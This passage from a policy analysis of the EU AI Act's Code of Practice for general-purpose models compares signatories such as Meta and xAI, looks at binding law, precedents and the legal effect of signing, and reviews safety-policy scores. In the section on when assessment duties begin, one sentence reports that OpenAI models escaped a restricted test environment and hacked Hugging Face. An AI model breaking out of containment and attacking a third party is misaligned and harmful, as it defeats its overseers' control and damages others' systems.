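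These companies may not share Meta's objections. Kaplan published Meta's decision and gave reasons for it. A company that is merely missing from the list of signatories may have studied the Code and rejected it, but it may also have put off deciding, or may not consider itself a provider on the EU market.

None of these developers has promised the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. If their models come under Article 55, the Office has to use its powers under the Act to obtain equivalent information. Several Chinese developers regularly publish their models' parameters, so information that arrives a month late may do little to limit harm.

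### What Meta and xAI signed in Washington

On 29 September 2026 Meta, xAI and four other companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Elon Musk signed for xAI, which was by then part of the rocket company SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do and on whether they behave as intended. They also promised to have an independent external auditor judge whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the AI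 Act and its fines.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about such a pact the week before, at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the accord.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code, which brings in external evaluators, is a little at odds with the promise its chief executive drafted to hire external auditors. The American auditor checks whether a company's controls work, while an evaluator under the Code tests the model itself. Even so, the promise makes it hard for Meta to object in principle to outside scrutiny.

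The accord had no dates at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed on some in December. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a first board review. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the deadlines depends on the release of a model, whereas the Code at least ties the Model Report to the release date. Under the accord, a company could meet every deadline and still launch a new model in January before any auditor had looked at it.

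The record of the two companies across these instruments is mixed:

| Commitment | Law behind it | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: Transparency and Copyright chapters | AI Act | Refused | Refused |
| Code: Safety and Security chapter | AI Act | Refused | Signed |
| Code on labelling AI-generated content | AI Act | Signed | Not listed in summer 2026 |
| White House joint commitment | None | Signed | Signed |

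Neither Meta nor xAI objects to voluntary commitments as such, and an objection to commitments backed by law doesn't fully explain their choices. It would explain Meta's refusal in Brussels and its later enthusiasm in Washington. But it doesn't explain their position on the labelling code, which the AI Act also backs, or xAI's signature on the safety chapter, which covers the most demanding duties in the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

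The obligations in each agreement, and who checks compliance, better explain which ones the companies accept. Meta has accepted a European code on labels and an American pact under which it writes its own standards. It has refused the AI Code of Practice, which would require it to explain to a regulator why the risks of each model are acceptable. xAI accepted that obligation but rejected those on copyright and documentation. Both companies seem to object to particular burdens, although Meta has described its objections only in general terms.

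Timing and politics complicate the comparison. The White House meeting came fourteen months after Kaplan's statement, and a run of AI hacking incidents in between had made it harder for any developer to refuse to make commitments. An American company also faces different consequences for refusing the American president than for refusing the Commission. Yet Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the EU's entire Code, attended the meeting and did not sign, as Stan reports. Whether a company signs in Brussels is evidently a poor guide to what it will do in Washington.

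The accord, which Zuckerberg and Musk both signed, also states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." That is hard to reconcile with a blanket dislike of regulation.

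## The case for binding rules in place of a code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for legislation two months after his company and five others signed the White House accord. Anthropic is also a full signatory of the EU's Code. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law on the most advanced models that begins with compulsory risk assessment. Members of the European Parliament and campaign groups have made related arguments about the EU Code since its drafting. Hardly any of them want to scrap the Code, but they all doubt that the public should depend on a company's willingness to promise a proper assessment.

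### What an optional text lets a company do

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that fixing this would take four months. The Code requires the company to hold the model back, but it could withdraw from the Code, release the model and argue that its existing safeguards satisfy the Act's general duty to mitigate risk. There is no sign that any company has done this, and a withdrawal the week before a launch would surely attract the AI Office's attention. Still, companies are least likely to keep to the Code when doing so is most expensive, which is also when the public most needs them to.

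Critics also object that the companies helped write the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, studied the drafting through interviews and lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* criticizes bilateral meetings for a few leading American companies. Chatham House notes that other participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

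Moving the rules into a statute wouldn't end the lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) made much the same complaint about the AI Act itself, that its final negotiators gave large technology companies "privileged and disproportionate access". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes Anthropic's confidential draft proposal for an American law, obtained by Politico, which would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic has a stake in where that threshold is set, and a less interested party might have proposed a lower one.

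A company must obey a law even after lobbying to weaken it, but it can decline to sign a voluntary code. In early 2025 Meta attacked the second draft of the Code as "regulatory overreach" in a lobby paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The experts later dropped some of what developers disliked, and Meta still declined to sign.

Finally, a voluntary code may attract the developers that need it least. Signing is a small burden for a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which already did much of what the Code requires, but a much larger one for a developer that has neglected these practices and would have to show the AI Office its evaluations.

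The list of signatories supports this only in part. xAI accepted the demanding safety chapter, and Meta may sincerely believe that the Code exceeds the Act. But a developer could also stay out for tactical reasons. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, warns of "strategic non-signatories" who expect regulators to start with companies that broke formal commitments. The Commission has since said that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, which should discourage the tactic if its staff can keep up. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

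Amodei's argument holds even if nearly every company signs the code and follows it. He writes that companies' voluntary efforts can't be a complete solution because "all it takes is the defection of one company" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The argument is stronger for AI than for many other products. The public gets most of the benefit of a voluntary code on salt if nine out of ten food companies follow it, but an attacker can still use the tenth AI developer's model if the other nine prevent theirs from helping to make a weapon.

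### Legislate, enforce or verify

The lawmakers who negotiated the AI Act feared that the Code would make compulsory parts of the Act optional. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, complained that the March 2025 draft let providers decide whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The eight signatories came from four party groups and included Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council under Spain's presidency. They cited EU Court of Justice rulings that the legislature must set the essential rules on a subject and may not delegate them. Ebers relied on a similar principle to make the opposite complaint, that the Code asked too much of companies.

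They still wanted a code, and asked Virkkunen to deliver a clear and strong one and to reject any version that departed from the Act's principles. The final text partly met their demands. Signatories must look for risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four risks that every signatory has to assess. Andrews reports that Benifei said lawmakers had secured important provisions on these rights and called for "real consequences for non-compliance". Voss thought the Code still narrowed the Act's scope. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the compromise but worried about its implementation.

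By autumn 2026, Voss's complaint was that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like (remarks to POLITICO, summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Civil society groups have also mostly asked for a tougher Code and for the Act to be left intact. In July 2025 a coalition of organisations and academics wanted companies to publish more of their risk-management documents (MLex, *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code*, 2025). That month, 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) defended the binding law and noted the strong criticism of the Code.

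In November 2026, three AI safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the heads of government in the European Council. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper also signed it, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the Commission to enforce both the Act and the Code in full, following up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also point out that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in tests. The letter does not call for the Code to be replaced.

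This is a different remedy from writing the content of an assessment into law. A statute can require a company to test for cyber-attack capabilities, but the requirement alone can't reveal whether the company ran the test badly or left out the worst results. CeSIA is willing to criticise voluntary pledges. Earlier that month, it said the Paris Call for AI Safety lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed that text, which promises shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA presumably finds the Code more worth defending because it is backed by the Act and its fines.

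Amodei goes furthest towards writing the duties into law, though for the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already asked for mandatory testing in June 2026. His November outline would require a company to assess risk every time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and even internal training or use, through a defined administrative process. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Two further principles would limit how far AI systems can improve their successors and how fast the whole industry advances.

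Amodei still supports voluntary action, though he thinks good examples cannot bind a company that ignores them. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others copy it to win over staff and customers. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and presents this as an early step towards the law Amodei wants. He also rejects a pause in AI development.

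Companies can sign a code while legislators are deadlocked. This is an advantage in the United States, where it is uncertain whether Congress will act. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. The advantage matters less in Europe, where Parliament and the Council have already passed a law.

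The leaders of 21 countries and the Commission also called for compulsory testing in September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists its law is already powerful enough. The EU is right that a duty exists, but its critics have a better case when they object that the Act says little about what the duty involves.

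### What the EIA Directive offers as a model

A developer cannot exempt its own project from the EIA Directive. A government can exempt a specific project in exceptional cases, or a project whose sole purpose is defence or responding to a civil emergency.

The Directive also sets a minimum for what every environmental report must contain, and national parliaments may require more. Competent experts must prepare the report, and the authority must have, or have access to, enough expertise to examine it.

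These rules set the topics a report must cover but leave most of the methods open. A report on a motorway has to cover effects on water, but the Directive doesn't specify which computer model a hydrologist should use. That weakens the argument that legislators can't regulate the content of an AI assessment because the technology changes too quickly. Test procedures may be out of date within months, but the main risks change more slowly. A law could name the risks that every provider must assess, require the evaluation before release and list what the report must cover, while a code continued to describe suitable tests.

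An annex to the AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation strategy and results, and any adversarial testing. But the annex names no particular risk to test for, and providers have to hand over the documentation only when the authorities ask for it. The Code lists four risks to test for and sets a deadline for the Model Report, and a company can decline both.

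Making consent depend on the assessment would be the largest change. The AI Office would have to approve a Model Report before launch, so a signatory could no longer send it three weeks afterwards. But it would need many more evaluators. With its present staff, the Office would probably either delay harmless models or approve reports it had barely read. The power to block a release that Amodei proposes for the government seems to be a compromise, since the government would test every frontier model but would not necessarily have to give each one a permit.

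Legislators would also have to decide when the duty begins. A motorway does little damage before it is built, so an assessment before construction is early enough, but an AI model can do harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A New York Times report summarised in Uuk's October newsletter calls this a murky area for enforcement, since the Act generally exempts testing before release. Amodei would start the duty when training begins, which deals with the problem better. The Code's lighter tests during development also take place before release, so a voluntary text can sometimes address a danger that the binding one handles poorly.

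### The carmakers' promise of 1998

The EU has relied on an industry's promise before. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre (g/km) by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers soon promised the same by 2009. The Commission accepted these commitments and did not propose a law, but it warned that it would consider one if the industry fell short.

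The industry achieved only about 70% of the promised reduction. Average emissions from new cars sold in the EU fell from about 186 g/km in 1995 to about 154 g/km in 2008. The promise was also collective, with no targets for individual carmakers, so a company that sold ever heavier cars could leave the reductions to its competitors.

In early 2007, when carmakers' voluntary commitment already looked likely to fail, the Commission announced that it would legislate. Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 set a binding average of 130 g/km of CO2 for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and set a penalty for missing it. A manufacturer 4 g/km over its target in 2015 owed €140 for every new car registered that year. The industry average fell below 130 g/km in 2013, two years early, and reached about 120 g/km in 2015.

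Official emissions therefore fell by about 2.5 g/km a year under the promise and by nearly 5 g/km a year afterwards. The law was only part of the reason. The recession pushed buyers towards smaller cars, several governments taxed cars according to their emissions, and manufacturers got better at the laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. The binding target probably still did better than the promise, but by a smaller margin than in the official figures.

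Defenders of the AI Code can reply that no binding duty backed the carmakers' promise. A manufacturer that ignored the 140 g/km target broke no law, and the Commission could only threaten to propose one, whereas a developer that ignores the Code still has to assess its models under Article 55. This reply is almost completely right, so the carmakers' failure is a poor guide to what will happen to the AI Code.

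The episode does show that the later law was effective because it set a numerical target for each company, and anyone could see from the annual figures who had missed it. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but doesn't specify by how much. The cheating on laboratory tests also supports the November letter, because someone has to check the measurements even when the legal target is exact.

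### X and the code on disinformation

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is a closer precedent, since it too came to be backed by a binding law. Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies joined in 2018 and promised, among other things, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. According to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, critics complained that the disinformation code had no means of enforcement. A stronger version followed in 2022.

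Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was already in force, and from late August it would require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Leaving the code did not exempt the company from that duty.

In 2025 the Commission and the national regulators made the disinformation code a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Joining is still voluntary, but the Commission uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a very large platform has done enough about disinformation. The independent audits that such platforms must undergo every year also cover their commitments under the code.

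The change gave companies a reason to promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop its fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status. Signatories to the AI Code could also drop commitments if that code gained more legal weight, but they could not opt out of a rule written into the Act.

The reply about binding duties applies only partly to X. No binding law existed in the code's early years, but one was about to take effect when X left. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, so leaving the code did not put the company beyond the Commission's reach. That offers defenders of the AI Code some encouragement, but the fine came two and a half years after X left, and an AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

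The grounds for the fine are more awkward for those defenders. The Commission penalised X under fairly specific rules, for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. When it announced the fine, it was still investigating whether X had done enough against illegal content and manipulated information to meet the broad duty to reduce systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act is more like that broad duty than the rule on advertising archives. This is only one case, and political pressure from Washington may have slowed the inquiry, but the case suggests that a regulator can enforce a legal duty more quickly when the law states exactly what a company has to do.

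## Does signing the Code mean a developer is presumed to comply?

A company that signs the Code is not presumed to comply with the AI Act, though signing gives it a convenient way to show that it does. Several lawyers, including Martin Ebers, have written that signing does create a presumption. A presumption would matter when the AI Office suspects that a company tested a model badly, because the Office would have to prove its case before the company had to defend itself.

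### What "rely on" means

Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, providers of general-purpose models "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that comply with a harmonised standard get a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers their duties. Those that use neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives providers of models with systemic risk the same options.

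In both articles, lawmakers used the word "presumption" for standards but not in the sentence on codes. They did the same in recital 117, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which calls codes "a central tool" for compliance but gives a presumption only to those who follow a standard. The distinction is probably not careless drafting, since it appears in all three places.

For example, if a lift manufacturer follows a harmonised standard for brakes, an inspector who thinks the brakes are unsafe has to show that the manufacturer misapplied the standard or that the standard itself falls short of the law. If the manufacturer designs the brakes in its own way, it has to show the inspector that they are safe enough.

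A company that can "rely on" a code gets some legal benefit from it, but less than a presumption of compliance. EU data protection law similarly lets a company use its adherence to an approved code as one element in showing that it complies. Adherence is probably good evidence, but the authority still decides how much weight to give it.

No provider of general-purpose models can currently claim a presumption of compliance, because no harmonised standard covers Articles 53 and 55. The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to request further standards, but these are for high-risk AI systems. If the Code carried a presumption, signatories would therefore have an advantage that no other developer could obtain.

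### Where the idea of a presumption came from

The legal publisher LexisNexis wrote in November 2024, when the Code was a first draft, that following a code brought a presumption of conformity until formal standards were in place. Ebers argued more narrowly in an April 2025 Verfassungsblog article that the Code would bring a presumption similar to that of a harmonised standard once the Commission had adopted it by an implementing act.

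For this, Ebers cited the second sentence of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which is about harmonised standards. Ebers doesn't explain how that sentence could also cover a code. Even on Ebers's reading, signatories would have no presumption of compliance today, because the Commission did not adopt an implementing act for the Code. The July 2026 amendments removed its power to do so.

The claim still appears in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which says that adherence to the Code is voluntary but that compliance with it "provides a presumption of conformity" with the matching parts of the Act. The paper cites the July 2026 amendments elsewhere, for a change to the rules on companies that adapt another firm's AI system. It is about whether the Act suits AI systems that act on their own, and little in it depends on the presumption, so the claim may be a slip.

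A lawyer who knows EU product-safety law well could easily assume that signing the Code brings a presumption of compliance. The Act's rules on high-risk systems come from that body of law, in which following the official technical document normally brings such a presumption. The Code looks like such a document, since experts wrote it at the Commission's invitation and the Commission endorsed it.

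Others describe the Code more cautiously. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes it as a set of measures that "help demonstrate compliance". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls it "an indicative compliance pathway". Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* goes further, warning clients that the Code does not provide legal certainty, partly because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

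According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, one of the Code's objectives is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

This sentence doesn't settle the dispute, though people sometimes use it as if it did. Conclusive evidence would end the argument in the company's favour, whereas an authority can overturn a presumption of conformity by showing that the product breaks the law. The Code could therefore create a presumption without being conclusive evidence. The wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) is a better argument against a presumption.

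The sentence is still useful, because the Code and the Act differ in places. Signatories promise to protect their models against theft, but the Code exempts any model less capable than at least one whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model. Article 55 has no such exemption and requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for every model with systemic risk. A signatory could therefore follow the Code, leave an exempt model unprotected, and still have to explain to the AI Office why that was adequate.

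### Recital 41 and the weight of a recital

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union stated in Recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They reasoned that codes therefore did not need such formal approval, and removed the Commission's power to approve them by implementing act.

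A recital is part of a law's preamble, or introduction, and carries less weight than the law's articles. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. In later cases the Court added that nobody can use a recital to interpret an article in a way that clearly contradicts the article's wording. Within those limits, judges often use recitals to work out what an unclear article means.

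Recital 41 has another weakness because it is part of the 2026 regulation but comments on Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 and left unchanged in 2026. A court could decide that the 2026 lawmakers misunderstood what the 2024 lawmakers meant.

That is unlikely here, because the recital matches the plain wording of both articles. A company claiming a presumption would have to persuade the Court to read one into a sentence that doesn't mention it, against the stated view of the two institutions that wrote the law. The recital also treats the lack of a presumption as an existing fact, so companies that signed in 2025 lost nothing in July 2026, although any that had accepted Ebers's or LexisNexis's view may have been disappointed.

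The recital matters more for interpreting the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). Under these articles, a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code must demonstrate compliance by other means, but the amended Act no longer contains a procedure for approving a code. On a very literal reading, no provider can now adhere to an approved code, and OpenAI would have to demonstrate compliance by other means, just as Meta does.

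Recital 41 avoids this result by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital also contains a mistake, because it refers to "Article 54(2)", which concerns the representatives of non-European companies, when it must mean Article 55(2). A court would very probably still accept the explanation, because the literal reading would make the Code useless for its only legal purpose and the sentence that allows providers to rely on codes does not require an approved one.

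### What the Commission found adequate

The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code on 1 August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that they examined all twelve commitments: one on transparency, one on copyright, and ten on safety and security. They compared these with the Act's duties, such as those on documentation, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

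The Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. It noted that the Code has no formal key performance indicators, the measurable targets that would show whether a commitment is working. The second draft had included some, but the Commission decided that the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, were good enough for the time being. It reserved the option to reassess the Code later, and emphasised that companies that take part must still meet their other duties under EU law, particularly on copyright.

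The Commission assessed only the text of the Code. It did not examine any signatory's models, and could hardly have done so, since it published its list of signatories the same day. This means that a company that does everything in the Code should normally meet its duties under the Act, but the finding cannot show that a particular company has done so.

Under the EIA Directive, a roads agency receives consent for a particular motorway and can start building unless a court intervenes. An AI developer never receives an equivalent decision on its model. The AI Office may read the Model Report and raise no objection, but this doesn't count as approval under the Act, and the Office could reopen the matter a year later.

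The July 2026 amendments moved the assessment from the AI Office and the AI Board to the Commission, which takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission must also keep checking whether the Code achieves its objectives. If it withdrew its finding, signatories would lose their main reason to expect that following the Code is enough to comply.

### What the Commission promised signatories

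The benefits of signing come mostly from what the European Commission has said about how it will supervise companies. Most importantly, it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Commission also says, in its answers on signing, that signatories earn "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take.

Signing the Code is a real advantage for a company's lawyers, because it has measures and deadlines that a compliance team can track. A signatory knows better than other companies what the AI Office will check, but can't be sure it will pass. The Commission's promise of "more legal certainty" is therefore compatible with Crowell & Moring's view that the Code does not provide legal certainty.

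The European Commission also promised leniency in the first year. If signatories had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, it would not treat them as having broken the Code or reproach them for violating the Act. It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them reach full compliance. It gave the security measures as an example of what might take time.

This promise offered less protection than it seems to, because the AI Office couldn't fine anyone until 2 August 2026. It probably helped signatories mainly by letting them admit gaps in their compliance without starting a dispute. A company that signs now cannot count on the same leniency, because the Commission has said it will enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026.

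The last benefit is a possible reduction in fines, which comes from the Act itself. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code when it sets a fine, and the Commission has indicated that it may treat measures taken under the Code as a mitigating factor. The Act does not set the size of any reduction, and a company seems unlikely to get one by pointing to a commitment it ignored.

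None of these benefits gives a signatory a defence against other people's claims. The Copyright chapter expressly leaves copyright law unaffected, so a newspaper publisher could sue a full signatory for copying its articles even if the signatory had followed every measure in the chapter. The court would decide the case under copyright law and would not have to accept the company's signature as a defence.

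### What the Commission told other developers to expect

A company outside the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis. The Commission warns that such a company may also receive more requests for information, and more requests for access to its models so that Commission staff can evaluate them. These requests could come at any point in a model's life and cover changes made after release.

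The Commission would send more information requests to companies that don't sign because it will know less about how they comply. This is fair up to a point, since signatories of the safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report without being asked. But a company might reasonably see the extra requests as a mild penalty for declining to sign a voluntary document.

The parts of this warning differ in legal force. The duty to demonstrate adequate means of compliance is in the Act. The gap analysis is only the Commission's example of how to meet that duty, and a company could choose another format without breaking any rule. A company must answer a formal request for information, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer.

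A company could also follow the whole Code without signing it. The Commission's web page offers the simpler route to companies that sign, so this company would still have to explain how it complies. Its gap analysis would be very short, however, and the Commission would struggle to argue that measures it had found adequate for OpenAI were inadequate for another company. A company that signs the Code but doesn't do what it promised arguably has to show other means of compliance, because the Act requires them from providers that "do not adhere" to a code.

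### One model released by three developers

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, and starts selling access to it on 1 March 2027. The model is not open-source. The company may have signed the whole Code, only the safety chapter (as xAI did), or nothing. In each case it must notify the Commission of the model and meet the same duties, but how it shows compliance depends on what it signed.

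| Duty under the Act | Full signatory | Signatory of the safety chapter only | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Model Documentation Form, on request | Its own document with the contents the Act lists, on request | Its own document with the contents the Act lists, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | The parts of the form meant for them | Its own document with the contents the Act lists | Its own document with the contents the Act lists |
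| Copyright policy | A policy that follows the Copyright chapter | Its own policy, and why it is adequate | Its own policy, and why it is adequate |
| Public summary of training content | The Commission's template | The Commission's template | The Commission's template |
| Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation | Framework and Model Report | Framework and Model Report | Its own methods and results, and why they are adequate |
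| Serious incidents | Reports under the chapter's procedure | Reports under the chapter's procedure | Reports without undue delay, under its own procedure |
| Cybersecurity | The chapter's security measures | The chapter's security measures | Its own measures, and why they are adequate |

The summary of training content is the same in every column because the Code does not cover it. The AI Office wrote a separate template for the summary, and every provider has to use it.

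The full signatory saves some work on documentation but may not give its customers much more information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a paper from November 2026, looks at companies that build hiring software on someone else's model.

According to this 2026 paper, providers outside the Code keep broad discretion over what they share, and the Code adds little to the limited information the Act already requires. The firm selling the hiring software must still show that its product complies with the rules on high-risk systems, but it may not have enough information about the model, whether or not the model's developer has signed the Code.

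The larger difference is in risk assessment. Suppose that in April 2027 the AI Office doubts whether the company properly tested the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

A company that has signed the safety chapter, alone or with the rest of the Code, should already have given the AI Office its Model Report. Staff can compare the tests in the report with the chapter's measures and ask about anything missing. A company that skipped a measure has broken its promise, but not necessarily the law. For instance, a report that arrives a month late misses the Code's deadline, but Article 55 sets no deadline for one. The company could still try to show that it met Article 55 in another way.

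If the company followed every measure, it has strong evidence of compliance. The AI Office could still find that the evaluation was not state of the art, perhaps because better tests had appeared since the experts wrote the Code. It would then have to explain why a method the Commission had called adequate was no longer good enough. Such findings will probably be rare, so a signatory that follows the Code may in practice be treated almost as if it were presumed to comply.

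A developer that has not signed the Code has more to explain than one that has. It must describe its tests, give the results and argue that its methods were adequate, without an agreed text to measure them against. If it has submitted a gap analysis, the AI Office can go through the gaps one by one. A good explanation is enough, since the Act allows methods other than the Code's, and a developer with better tests than the Code requires should have no trouble giving one.

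All three developers therefore have to demonstrate compliance, though this is easier for the signatories. Only a company that followed a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to prove otherwise.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must establish that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently, whether or not the provider signed the Code. It cannot fine a company merely for not signing.

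The outcome is less clear when a non-signatory's explanation does not convince the Commission, but the Commission cannot prove that the company's tests were inadequate. The Commission could argue that the company has breached its duty to "demonstrate" compliance, which would put much of the burden of proof back on the company. The company would reply that nobody should pay a fine for an unproven breach. Both readings are defensible. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these rules, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

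If the Commission proved a breach of Article 55, a company with a global turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Either signatory could ask for a reduction based on the safety measures it had carried out. For a breach of the duty to have a copyright policy, only the full signatory could cite relevant commitments under the Code.

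## Do signatories assess their models better than developers outside the Code?

Nobody outside the AI Office can yet say with much confidence whether signatories assess their models better, because the documents needed for a proper comparison go to the AI Office and are not public. Anthropic and OpenAI, both full signatories, have stronger published safety policies than most developers, but they were already ahead when they signed. Some other signatories look no better than Meta, which did not sign.

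### Twelve safety policies compared

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies on managing the most severe risks of their models, and a few others joined later. These policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are forerunners of the Framework that the Code requires.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They based their 65 weighted criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides up responsibility for them. The researchers scored each company on each criterion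 and gave their reasoning with quotations from the policy, so others can check all 780 judgements.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers accept that this may be natural for a young industry judged by the practices of much older ones. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the demanding scale only partly explains the low scores.

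Seven of the twelve companies have signed the Code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five are Meta, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Signatories therefore had both the highest and the lowest scores, and every developer outside the Code scored between them.

Scores on individual criteria show a similar spread. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Microsoft and Cohere scored 25% on the same criterion, but so did G42, and the median was zero.

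SaferAI's earlier ratings, from July 2025, allow a more direct comparison with Meta. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The four companies that went on to sign the safety chapter averaged about 27%, nearly five points more than Meta. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the average falls to 19%, three points less than Meta.

Mistral's record is some evidence against treating a signature as a sign of good practice. The company promised in Seoul to publish a safety policy and was the first to commit to the Code, but it was not among the twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. Meta, which did not sign the Code, was among them.

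All of this evidence is about company documents. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had made a commitment, and they warn that its practice may differ. A company could test its models more thoroughly than its vague policy suggests, or ignore an excellent policy when a launch is running late.

### How the policies measure up to the Code

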